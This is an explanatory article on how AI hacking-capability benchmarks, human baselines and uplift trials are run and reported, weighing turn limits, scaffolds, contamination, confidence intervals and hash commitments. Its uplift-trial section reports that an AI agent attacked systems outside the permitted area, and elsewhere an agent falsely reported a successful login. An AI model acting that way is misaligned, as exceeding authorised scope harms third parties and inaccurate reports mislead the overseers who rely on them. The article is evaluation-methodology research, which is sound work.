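Lee and Brumley set their limit in turns because, with a time or money limit, results partly depend on the company that runs the model. A time limit penalises a model whose provider is slow during the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro took nearly four hours on average to first reach the faulty code, while Claude Haiku 4.5 took less than three minutes. The gap was much smaller in turns, with 144 for Gemini and 32 for Claude. A money limit penalises models with higher prices and depends on billing details. When Lee and Brumley sent requests directly to the providers instead of through an intermediary, they could reuse stored text at a discount, which halved their costs and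 left the scores unchanged.

The amount of effort in a turn varies between models. Under the same 300-turn limit, an average attempt cost $0.77 with MiniMax M2.7 and $204 with Mythos Preview. Some models think much longer in each turn, and the benchmark's instructions encourage models to use several tools at once.

A turn limit suits researchers who want to compare models, but an attacker cares more about money, and a defender deciding how quickly to install a fix cares about time. Lee and Brumley limited only turns, but they also recorded time and cost. Defenders can therefore see that when Mythos Preview got past V8's sandbox, it took about two hours on average, starting from the published fix.

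They also tested how much the scaffold affects the results. In a second setting, the scaffold nudged a model to submit its work, continue or wrap up. In a third, used only for GPT-5.5, they replaced the scaffold with Codex, OpenAI's command-line tool. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each level at least once in three attempts.

| Model and setting | Gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
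|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, main | 35 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, nudges | 37 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5, main | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, nudges | 22 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 20 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, main | 16 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, nudges | 8 | 0 | $20 |

Nudges raised GPT-5.5's result from 13 flaws in the main setting to 22, and seemed to cut Gemini's from 16 to 8. Part of Gemini's drop may have nothing to do with the model's ability, because its runs with nudges also had about three times as many connection failures that ended an attempt early. Gemini leads in the main setting and GPT-5.5 leads with nudges, so a report that included only one setting would have given readers a misleadingly firm ranking.

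Lee and Brumley argue that the public models did not fail for lack of turns, because many attempts stalled well before the limit. This is only partly convincing. Stopping early doesn't show that a model could go no further, and GPT-5.5 got further on nine more flaws when the scaffold prompted it to continue. Their argument is stronger for the top level, since these prompts did not lead any public model to run its own code.

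Using more tokens helped Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. A score obtained under such a limit is a lower bound on what the model can do.

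Limits can also distort trends. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that fixed-budget tests can underestimate newer models in particular. AISI nevertheless uses a limit of only 2.5 million tokens for its shorter hacking tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a constant limit makes models comparable over time, and that without it the latest models would succeed too often for the test to measure them. The low limit is reasonable for tracking change, but readers shouldn't take the resulting scores as the most a model can do.

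### How much of a score belongs to the scaffold

In the small-model experiment by Riegler and colleagues, success depended almost entirely on the scaffold. A model with 1.2 billion parameters found all nine planted flaws in a program of about 550 lines when it ran inside a pipeline with hand-written patterns for suspicious code and a collection of ready-made inputs. Without the handcrafted parts, it triggered none.

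The unaided model found two faulty lines of code when the researchers gave it credit for location alone, and it correctly named the type of fault in only one of them. Some of its attempted attacks contained placeholder text instead of actual input.

In the full pipeline, the patterns and ready-made inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws. The only flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code had already been found by another part of the pipeline. The headline "A 1.2-billion-parameter model found every flaw" would therefore be badly misleading.

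The 9 out of 9 is also a poor measure of the pipeline. The researchers had improved it over five versions while testing it on these same nine flaws, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't generalise. An early version reported a perfect score because it was reading the names of the flaws from comments in the program. The gap between 9 and 0 is better evidence, because the model and the program stayed the same. It shows that the scaffold made a large difference for one very small model on one small program. Riegler and colleagues did not test a larger model, so they can't say whether one would have needed the scaffold.

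They do cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) with a stronger model, in which success on 89 general computing tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on which publicly available scaffold the model used. This seems to conflict with Galea Curmi and Wilde's finding that a better scaffold barely helped GPT-5.5. The difference may be because Galea Curmi and Wilde were improving a scaffold that already worked, while a public ranking also includes bad ones. If so, strong models need a competent scaffold but gain little from further refinement.

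Hints can have a similar effect. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 scored 32% with the least information and 46% with more concrete hints, using the same tool and the same number of attempts. A report should therefore state which tools the model had and what information it received at the start.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to stealing data from a protected database, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation is expensive to run, so AISI made only ten attempts with each leading model.

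Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer version of the model, which completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer one was twice as good. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the standard exact method for success counts. Each interval is roughly the range of true success rates compatible with the result.

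| Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, earlier report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. To have a good chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so this is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

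Riegler and colleagues quote 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 from an AISI report of 30 April, but AISI later reported 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The later figure is better to cite because it is AISI's most recent, though the difference is too small to affect any conclusion. AISI's results for expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles also differ. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview solved 73%, whereas Riegler and colleagues quote 68.6% from the April report. AISI may have changed the puzzles or added runs. A short note on what changed would save readers from guessing.

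Counting only complete attacks discards much of the information from an expensive test, so AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. This was 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model at the time. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview's advantage therefore came mostly from its three complete attacks, which readers can work out only if they have both the average and the number of complete attacks.

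*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) takes a middle course by grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones, but it used only five runs per model. In AISI's chart, the number of runs varies between models. Some had ten runs with the full budget, but others had only five, after 10 or 15 runs with a tenth of it. This difference affects claims about which model was first to complete the range. A model with a 20% chance of completing it per run has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs, but only a 67% chance in five. The chart's shaded bands run from each model's worst run to its best, so they tend to widen with more runs, and a model with fewer runs can look more consistent than it is.

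Testers can make better use of a limited budget by varying the number of attempts per task. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind AISI's *Optimal stopping*, describes a method that repeats a task only until the estimate is precise enough. In a test with 200 tasks and ten planned attempts at each, it removed between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The method is more cautious about stopping with weak models, where rare successes matter most. This is important for hacking tests, because stopping after a few failures could miss a dangerous ability that appears once in 50 attempts.

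*Don't Pass@𝑘* recommends replacing pass@k with estimates of the average success rate, reported with their uncertainty. In its experiments, mostly on mathematics competitions, this gave more stable rankings from fewer attempts. This is a sensible way to rank models, but reports on hacking ability should still give pass@k, because an attacker who can retry cares about the chance of at least one success. Testers can calculate both from the same runs.

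### Different versions under one name

The two versions of Mythos Preview also caused confusion about tests other than The Last Ones. Some commentators argued that Anthropic had exaggerated because GPT-5.5 matched the model on several tests. Epoch AI found that some of those tests had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was considerably stronger, so both sides had accurate figures for different versions of the model.

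Scores for older models can also change without much notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those tested at launch. A reader who takes the old score from one document and the new score from another may therefore measure the combined improvement from several updates.

To measure how large an advance Mythos Preview was, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index of hacking ability. It first adjusted some scores because a perfect result was not always possible. ExploitGym's creators privately estimated that 60% to 70% of its flaws allow code execution when common defences are off, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum. Mythos Preview's 157 successes therefore counted as 27% of what was achievable instead of 17% of all the flaws. Any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results on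 the index.

On the index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It reached in April the level that the trend would have predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The evidence for a real jump is good, but the size of the jump is uncertain, so reporting "seven months" without the interval is misleading.

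Combining benchmarks reduces the influence of any one of them, but the index still mixes tests with different numbers of attempts, and most of the tests measure exploitation. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. Epoch AI also had to leave out the model's success on Cooling Tower because AISI had published the number of complete attacks but not the average number of steps.

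Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough, so it looked at real disclosures. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a better model, or it could reflect more attempts, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use. Results from curl, a widely used and heavily checked data transfer tool, point towards more attempts. Its maintainers had already used other AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was uncertain.

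### Remembered answers and perfect scores

The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and so are explanations of how to exploit them, so a model may have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. Lee and Brumley tell each model that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and should ignore anything it thinks it remembers, but an instruction can't remove what a model has learned. Their random checks are more effective, because an exploit copied from the internet with fixed memory addresses will fail. However, a model could still remember the general method and work out the new addresses. Lee and Brumley saw models use known techniques much as human experts do, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

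By September 2026 the benchmark was also saturated. OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the benchmark can't show whether Astra's successor is better. On ExploitGym, which was not yet saturated, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol scored 30.3%.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company, concerned about contamination, built a new version of ExploitBench with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On these flaws, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them as part of an attack. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported, so this is strong evidence of real ability.

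The new test supports the claim that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show how much contamination had raised the original score, because the new flaws may be harder or easier to exploit than the original ones. With only 20 flaws, each is worth five percentage points, and a model that exploited ten would have a 95% interval of about 27% to 73%. OpenAI also keeps the benchmark private, which helps prevent future contamination but means outsiders can't check the result.

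Carlini and colleagues had taken the idea further in April by focusing on zero-days in real software. This prevents models from relying on memorized answers, but it makes comparisons harder because nobody knows how many flaws the software contained. Once the maintainers fix a flaw, the next model is also tested on slightly different software.

### Tests with room at the top

Irregular designed its FrontierCyber benchmark to combine real targets with a fixed set of tasks. It has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prescribed route to success. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty and tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set.

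| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Overall, Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The zeros in the last row are useful because they show that the test can still register improvement. Results by difficulty also show where the progress happened, which a single score of 38% would not.

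But the models did not consistently do worse on challenges labelled as harder. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Humans may be poor at predicting which challenges are difficult for a model, or the differences may be due to chance. Until Irregular can tell which, readers should not take "solves 39% of Hard challenges" to mean that the model can handle most easier targets.

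Irregular's other tests show that the room a test leaves for improvement can affect a comparison. On its short, well-defined tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the average success rate rose from 85% to 100%, the largest gain possible. On ten longer attack scenarios, it rose from 27% to 59%. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of those ten scenarios, so the same runs could be reported as 59% or as nine out of ten.

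### A whole model judged by one benchmark

When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, government testers ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. In a joint assessment with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed the model on a general scale of hacking ability (CAISI, 2026). The scale uses a statistical method similar to those exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A gain of 400 points means the odds of solving a task are ten times as high.

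Kimi K3's score came only from ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in one piece of software, while the other models' scores came from many tasks in several areas of hacking. CAISI therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval and explained why. This is better than printing a single number, but the interval probably still understates the uncertainty. It can account for the small number of tasks, but results on 41 browser flaws don't show whether a model can find its way through a company network.

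In CAISI's results from The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model. The ranking was the same on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. Zero out of 41 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, or three or four flaws, which is still far below 20. The claim that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models is therefore fairly secure, but its exact position on the general scale is uncertain.

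## Comparing models with human experts

Benchmark scores rank models against each other but don't show whether a task would take a person ten minutes or a month. To show that, a report needs a human baseline, which is a measurement or estimate of how people of stated skill perform on the same task. Published baselines range from a colleague's remark to a randomised trial, and the comparison group may be students, paid professionals or the fastest of several hundred teams.

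### Experts' estimates of duration

The easiest way to get a baseline is to ask experts how long they would need. AISI used this kind of estimate for The Last Ones, a simulated attack, and reported 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives 14 hours for the same attack. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not guess how different the other was.

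The paper also shows that the number of steps completed is a poor measure of the amount of work done. The best run by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and another 8 for the last ten.

Carlini and colleagues offer a looser comparison. They write that Mythos Preview produced exploits in hours that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many testers gave this estimate or what it was based on, and "weeks" could mean 80 hours of work or a fortnight in which the testers also did other things. Many penetration testers rarely write exploits for browsers or operating systems, so a specialist might have given a shorter estimate.

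Rough estimates of how long an expert would take are good enough for some purposes. If a model needs three hours for work that takes an expert between one and four weeks, defenders have less time to install fixes whichever figure is right. An error of that size matters much more when researchers use the estimates to calculate a trend.

### Rank in a competition

Capture-the-flag competitions provide hundreds of human results at little cost. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025), a Palisade Research report, describes entering OpenAI's GPT-5 in three such competitions. In the hardest, the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, the model finished 25th, which the report summarises as outperforming 93% of humans.

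The 93% is a share of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge. Another 347 teams registered but solved nothing, and including them would raise the figure to 97%. The report's introduction calls the defeated competitors "human experts", but a team without an expert can solve one challenge. In the other two competitions, GPT-5 finished 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518.

Reporting that GPT-5 placed between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world could mislead readers, because those teams finished 24th and 26th, far below their usual level. Strong teams may have little reason to aim for first place in a qualifying round, or may have entered without their best players.

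The model and the human teams also worked under different conditions. The researchers pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's Codex, and when a solution from ChatGPT failed, they showed it the error message. A model can work on many challenges at once, while a small team has to choose which to attempt. This may be why GPT-5 spent a third of the ASIS event in the top three and then fell to 25th as people had more time. If the event had ended while GPT-5 was third, it would have "outperformed 99% of humans".

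Unlike most public benchmarks, the competitions used newly written challenges, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers.

Human results also increasingly include help from AI. At another event, Reworr and colleagues observed that at least one in four participants used AI. In *Skill or Shortcut*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of data from a security training competition at Carnegie Mellon University and concluded that students can now get right answers without building the skill. Organisers who want a human baseline therefore need to know which teams used AI.

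NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges, had separate entries for human-only teams and AI-agent teams. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. People supervised the AI teams, so the competition compared people using AI with people working without it. The AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, so comparing averages would overstate their lead over the best human-only teams. Counting only teams that solved at least one challenge, as the Palisade report did, would have excluded more than half of the human-only teams.

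### The fastest human time

Some benchmarks use times from human competitions, instead of ranks, as a point of comparison. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) notes that Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, uses first solve time, the time the fastest team took to solve a challenge. Organisers record this time automatically, and it gives a rough order of difficulty.

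The fastest team's time can greatly understate the human effort a challenge takes. One of the ASIS challenges that GPT-5 solved, a cryptography challenge called Empties, took the fastest team 25 minutes. The median among successful teams was 5 hours 52 minutes, about 14 times as long. The fastest time also tends to fall as more teams enter, even if the challenge and the typical player stay the same.

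Comparing a model with the median human team can exaggerate the model's speed advantage. Reworr and colleagues measured human times from when the organisers published the Empties challenge, so a team that spent five hours on other puzzles and then one hour on Empties would have a time of six hours. GPT-5 took 35 minutes, which was ten times as fast as the median successful team and ten minutes slower than the fastest. Both human times come only from the 32 of 368 teams that solved the challenge.

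A time on the competition clock also doesn't show how many people were working. If four people solved a puzzle together in 25 minutes, they spent up to 100 minutes of labour on it.

### Professionals and agents on the same network

Lin and colleagues avoided many of these problems by having people and AI agents do the same job, which was to look for vulnerabilities in a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They recruited ten security professionals through referrals, online communities and professional organisations, paid each a flat $2,000, and asked each to work for at least ten hours.

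They also ran six existing AI agents and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to helper models, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout and the other used a mixture of models. Each version ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

The score added a measure of each flaw's severity to a measure of its technical complexity. The table shows the leading participants and two agents that used GPT-5.

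| Participant | Submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 | 1st |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 | 2nd |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 | 3rd |
| Professional 4 | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 | 4th |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 | 7th |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 11th |

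The headline result, that ARTEMIS came second and beat nine of the ten professionals, applies only to the better of its two versions. The other beat five. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule, because the better version would have come third if scored only on complexity or only on the number of valid findings. Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded complex attacks, although penetration testers normally prioritize flaws that are easy to exploit.

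The agents made many more mistakes than the professionals. The researchers rejected 7 of the 22 findings from the two ARTEMIS versions, but only 2 of the professionals' 71. One rejection in each group was for a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the system had sent it back to the login page. The time people spend checking such reports adds to the agent's cost.

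The published cost comparison is easy to misread. The paper's summary reports that ARTEMIS placed second and that certain versions of it cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional, and the $18 version placed seventh. The $60 figure is an average US salary converted to an hourly rate. It is less than the researchers paid their participants per hour, if the participants worked ten hours. The agents' costs cover only the use of the models, not the time of the researcher who watched each run and could stop it.

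A good human comparison can also show where people and models differ, which a single score would hide. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that let them control a Windows computer through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS missed it because it had trouble with such interfaces. But ARTEMIS got into an old server that every professional had missed, because their browsers could not open its outdated web page and ARTEMIS worked from the command line.

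Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The university's IT staff also knew about the study and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. Real penetration tests usually last longer, one to two weeks. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, so the study can't show how often it would come second in repeated trials. The models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of the gap between people and the best models now.

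### Time horizons

A time horizon combines a model's results on many tasks into one number. It is the time human experts need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks, and other groups have applied it to hacking.

Researchers first give each task a human time. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

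p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(s × log₂(t/h)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each length, with these results:

| Expert time | Tasks solved | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 88% |
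| 30 minutes | 7 of 10 | 73% |
| 1 hour | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 3 of 10 | 27% |
| 4 hours | 1 of 10 | 12% |

The best fit has h at one hour and s at about 1. On the same curve, success is 80% at about 23 minutes, so a report could truthfully give this model a horizon of one hour or 23 minutes. If success fell half as steeply, the 50% horizon would still be one hour, but the 80% horizon would be only nine minutes. Neither horizon measures how long the model itself works, so a model with a one-hour horizon might finish in three minutes.

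Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, compared models with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, from early 2026, had horizons of about three hours when allowed two million tokens per task. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

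AISI uses a stricter 80% threshold, with its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's wording for an older model is a good example of how to report a horizon. It estimated that in its set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks were similar to those in its tests.

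These results depend heavily on how long each task is thought to take a human expert. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, so the test could no longer show where its success rate would begin to fall. The time horizon of such a model is partly a guess about how it would perform on harder tasks that are not in the test.

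If experts overestimated the time every task takes by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be correct. If the percentage error grows with task length, the doubling time will be wrong too. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the one-hour tasks were timed correctly but the "eight-hour" tasks really take four, there were only two doublings, or one every six months. AISI checked its trend by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend much on any one model, but the check can't detect errors in the human times, because every model's result uses the same ones.

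Horizons from different studies don't belong on the same chart. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a June 2025 study, relied entirely on estimated human times and gave the best models at the time a horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, but Lyptus put it at three hours. Models probably improved faster than the early trend suggested, but differences in tasks, human times and test conditions may account for much of the tenfold gap. For example, each model in the earlier work had only one attempt per task, as Peters (2025) acknowledged in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*.

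### People with and without AI

The comparisons so far test whether a model can match a person. Many policy questions depend more on how much a model adds to what a person could already do. An uplift trial measures this by giving AI to some participants and not others.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the newest trial of hacking. The researchers recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly decided who in each pair could use AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of a simulated company network and received 1,000 yuan (about $150). The AI was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash running in Claude Code, a tool that lets a model execute commands. The researchers chose this combination partly because it rarely refused to help with authorised tests. They also had the AI attack the network once on its own.

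| Result | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, mean (median) | 15.3 (14) | 5.6 (2) | 22 |
| Mean score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Found flaws in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI had more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is harder to summarise. AI multiplied the mean number of findings by 2.7 and the median by seven, because most people without AI found little but a few did very well, including the person with the highest score in the trial.

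The AI running alone had more findings than the average person using it, but it stayed in the outer part of the network, while 13 of the 20 people with AI got further. A count of findings alone could therefore mislead readers about what people contributed. In several cases, a participant told the model to give up on a target where it was stuck and try another. These results suggest that human direction still mattered for this fairly cheap model, though one run is weak evidence of what the AI could do alone.

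The trial may overstate uplift for working professionals. In a separate survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience, Yu and colleagues found that 95% had used AI for such work in the past year. If the trial's participants were similar, those without AI had lost a tool they normally rely on, and may have done worse than testers who had never used AI. Flat pay also gave them little reason to persist when stuck.

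*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier and larger trial, conducted for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, with very different results. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

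Readers can easily mistake "not statistically significant" for "no effect". For example, if each group had included 40 novices and AI had raised completion from 30% to 48%, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about −3 to +39 points. That result would be consistent both with no uplift and with AI more than doubling the success rate. The harder attacks provide even less information about small effects, because nearly everyone fails them and the results don't distinguish who came closer.

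In this trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. Aguirre and colleagues therefore measured the uplift from models as the companies offered them, including their safeguards, while Yu and colleagues chose a model that seldom refused. The trials also differed in the participants' skills, the tools and the definition of success, so the difference between their effects does not measure a year of AI progress.

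Uplift trials take months, and models change during that time. RAND, the research organisation that ran the larger trial, published the results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code with newer models had solved every challenge from the trial in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. A policymaker who read only the May report would have greatly underestimated what was possible by late June.

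The June study, however, included no novices. The researchers ran the agents themselves and occasionally dealt with programs that had stopped responding. Their conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is plausible, but it's an inference from the model's performance. One model also saved time by using access that another had left on the same target. Testers can prevent this by resetting the target between runs.

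### What readers need to know about the people

Reports often leave out the details that make these comparisons meaningful. In another field, *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Forty-nine included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the human participants.

The cases above show which details can change a reader's conclusion. A report should state how many people took part, what skills they had, and how the researchers found and paid them. It should also state how long they worked, which tools they could use (including AI), and whether the model had the same time and information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, includes most of these details. For competitions, readers also need to know which teams the researchers counted and whether a reported time is the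 fastest, the median or the average.

An accurate comparison can be short. A report could describe the ASIS result this way: "With researchers passing on its errors, GPT-5 finished 25th among the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge in a qualifying round." That is less striking than "AI beats 93% of human experts", but readers are much less likely to misunderstand it.

### Expert judgment when a trial is impractical

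Few people can write a reliable exploit for a modern browser, and one exploit can take them weeks. A trial comparing them with a model would need many of these specialists at once, and flaws they hadn't already studied. For such tasks, expert judgment may be the only human comparison available, and experts can give much more informative assessments than "this would have taken weeks".

Cheng and colleagues quote an example from Seunghyun Lee, who co-created ExploitBench. For one of the V8 flaws in the benchmark, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had discussed the same approach privately with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique that the model could have copied.

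This account identifies the expert, the approach he considered and his reason for rejecting it, so other specialists can question each part. It also records that the model carried out a plan two experts had decided wasn't worth trying, which a time estimate would not show. But the experts might have succeeded if they had tried, and they had little need to, since a working exploit already existed. This is also a single case, which the researchers chose because it was impressive.

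Testers could strengthen such judgments by asking several specialists separately, before showing them what the model did. Each could describe how they would approach the flaw and estimate how long they would need and how likely they would be to succeed. If the testers published all the answers, readers could see whether the experts agreed.

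## Checking claims about flaws that cannot yet be published

Specialists can judge a model's exploits only if they can see them. In an April 2026 post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that over 99% of what it had found still had no fix. Describing those flaws would have shown attackers where to look, so the team published its largest claim without details.

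For evidence, Carlini and colleagues instead published fingerprints of secret documents, reported how often outside contractors agreed with the model, and described a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Project Glasswing is the programme through which Anthropic gave the model to selected partners.

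### Fingerprints of secret documents

The April post contains 15 hash commitments. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The function Anthropic used, SHA-3-224, always gives 56 characters. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. A commitment works like this:

1. The company writes a report on the flaw and adds a line of random characters.
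2. It runs the file through the hash function and publishes only the fingerprint.
3. Outsiders save a dated copy of the fingerprint.
4. Once a fix exists or a deadline passes, the company publishes the exact file, including the random line.
5. Anyone can run the file through the same function and compare the result with the saved fingerprint.

Publishing the fingerprint doesn't reveal the flaw, because nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from it. The company also can't swap in a better document later, because nobody knows how to make two files with the same fingerprint.

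The random line matters when outsiders could guess the document's text. Suppose a company publishes the hash of a sentence made up of "We found a critical flaw in" and a program's name. An attacker can hash that sentence with 10,000 different program names in less than a second and see which hash matches the published one. If the company adds 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, the attacker has to try about 3 × 10^38 versions for every name.

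A full report or exploit is usually too long to guess, so the risk in Anthropic's case is small. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), which explains a later and much larger set of commitments, lists what goes into each hashed document and doesn't mention random text. Anthropic leaves fields blank when it lacks the information, and a document with many blanks is easier to guess. A line of random text would be easy to add and would make guessing harder.

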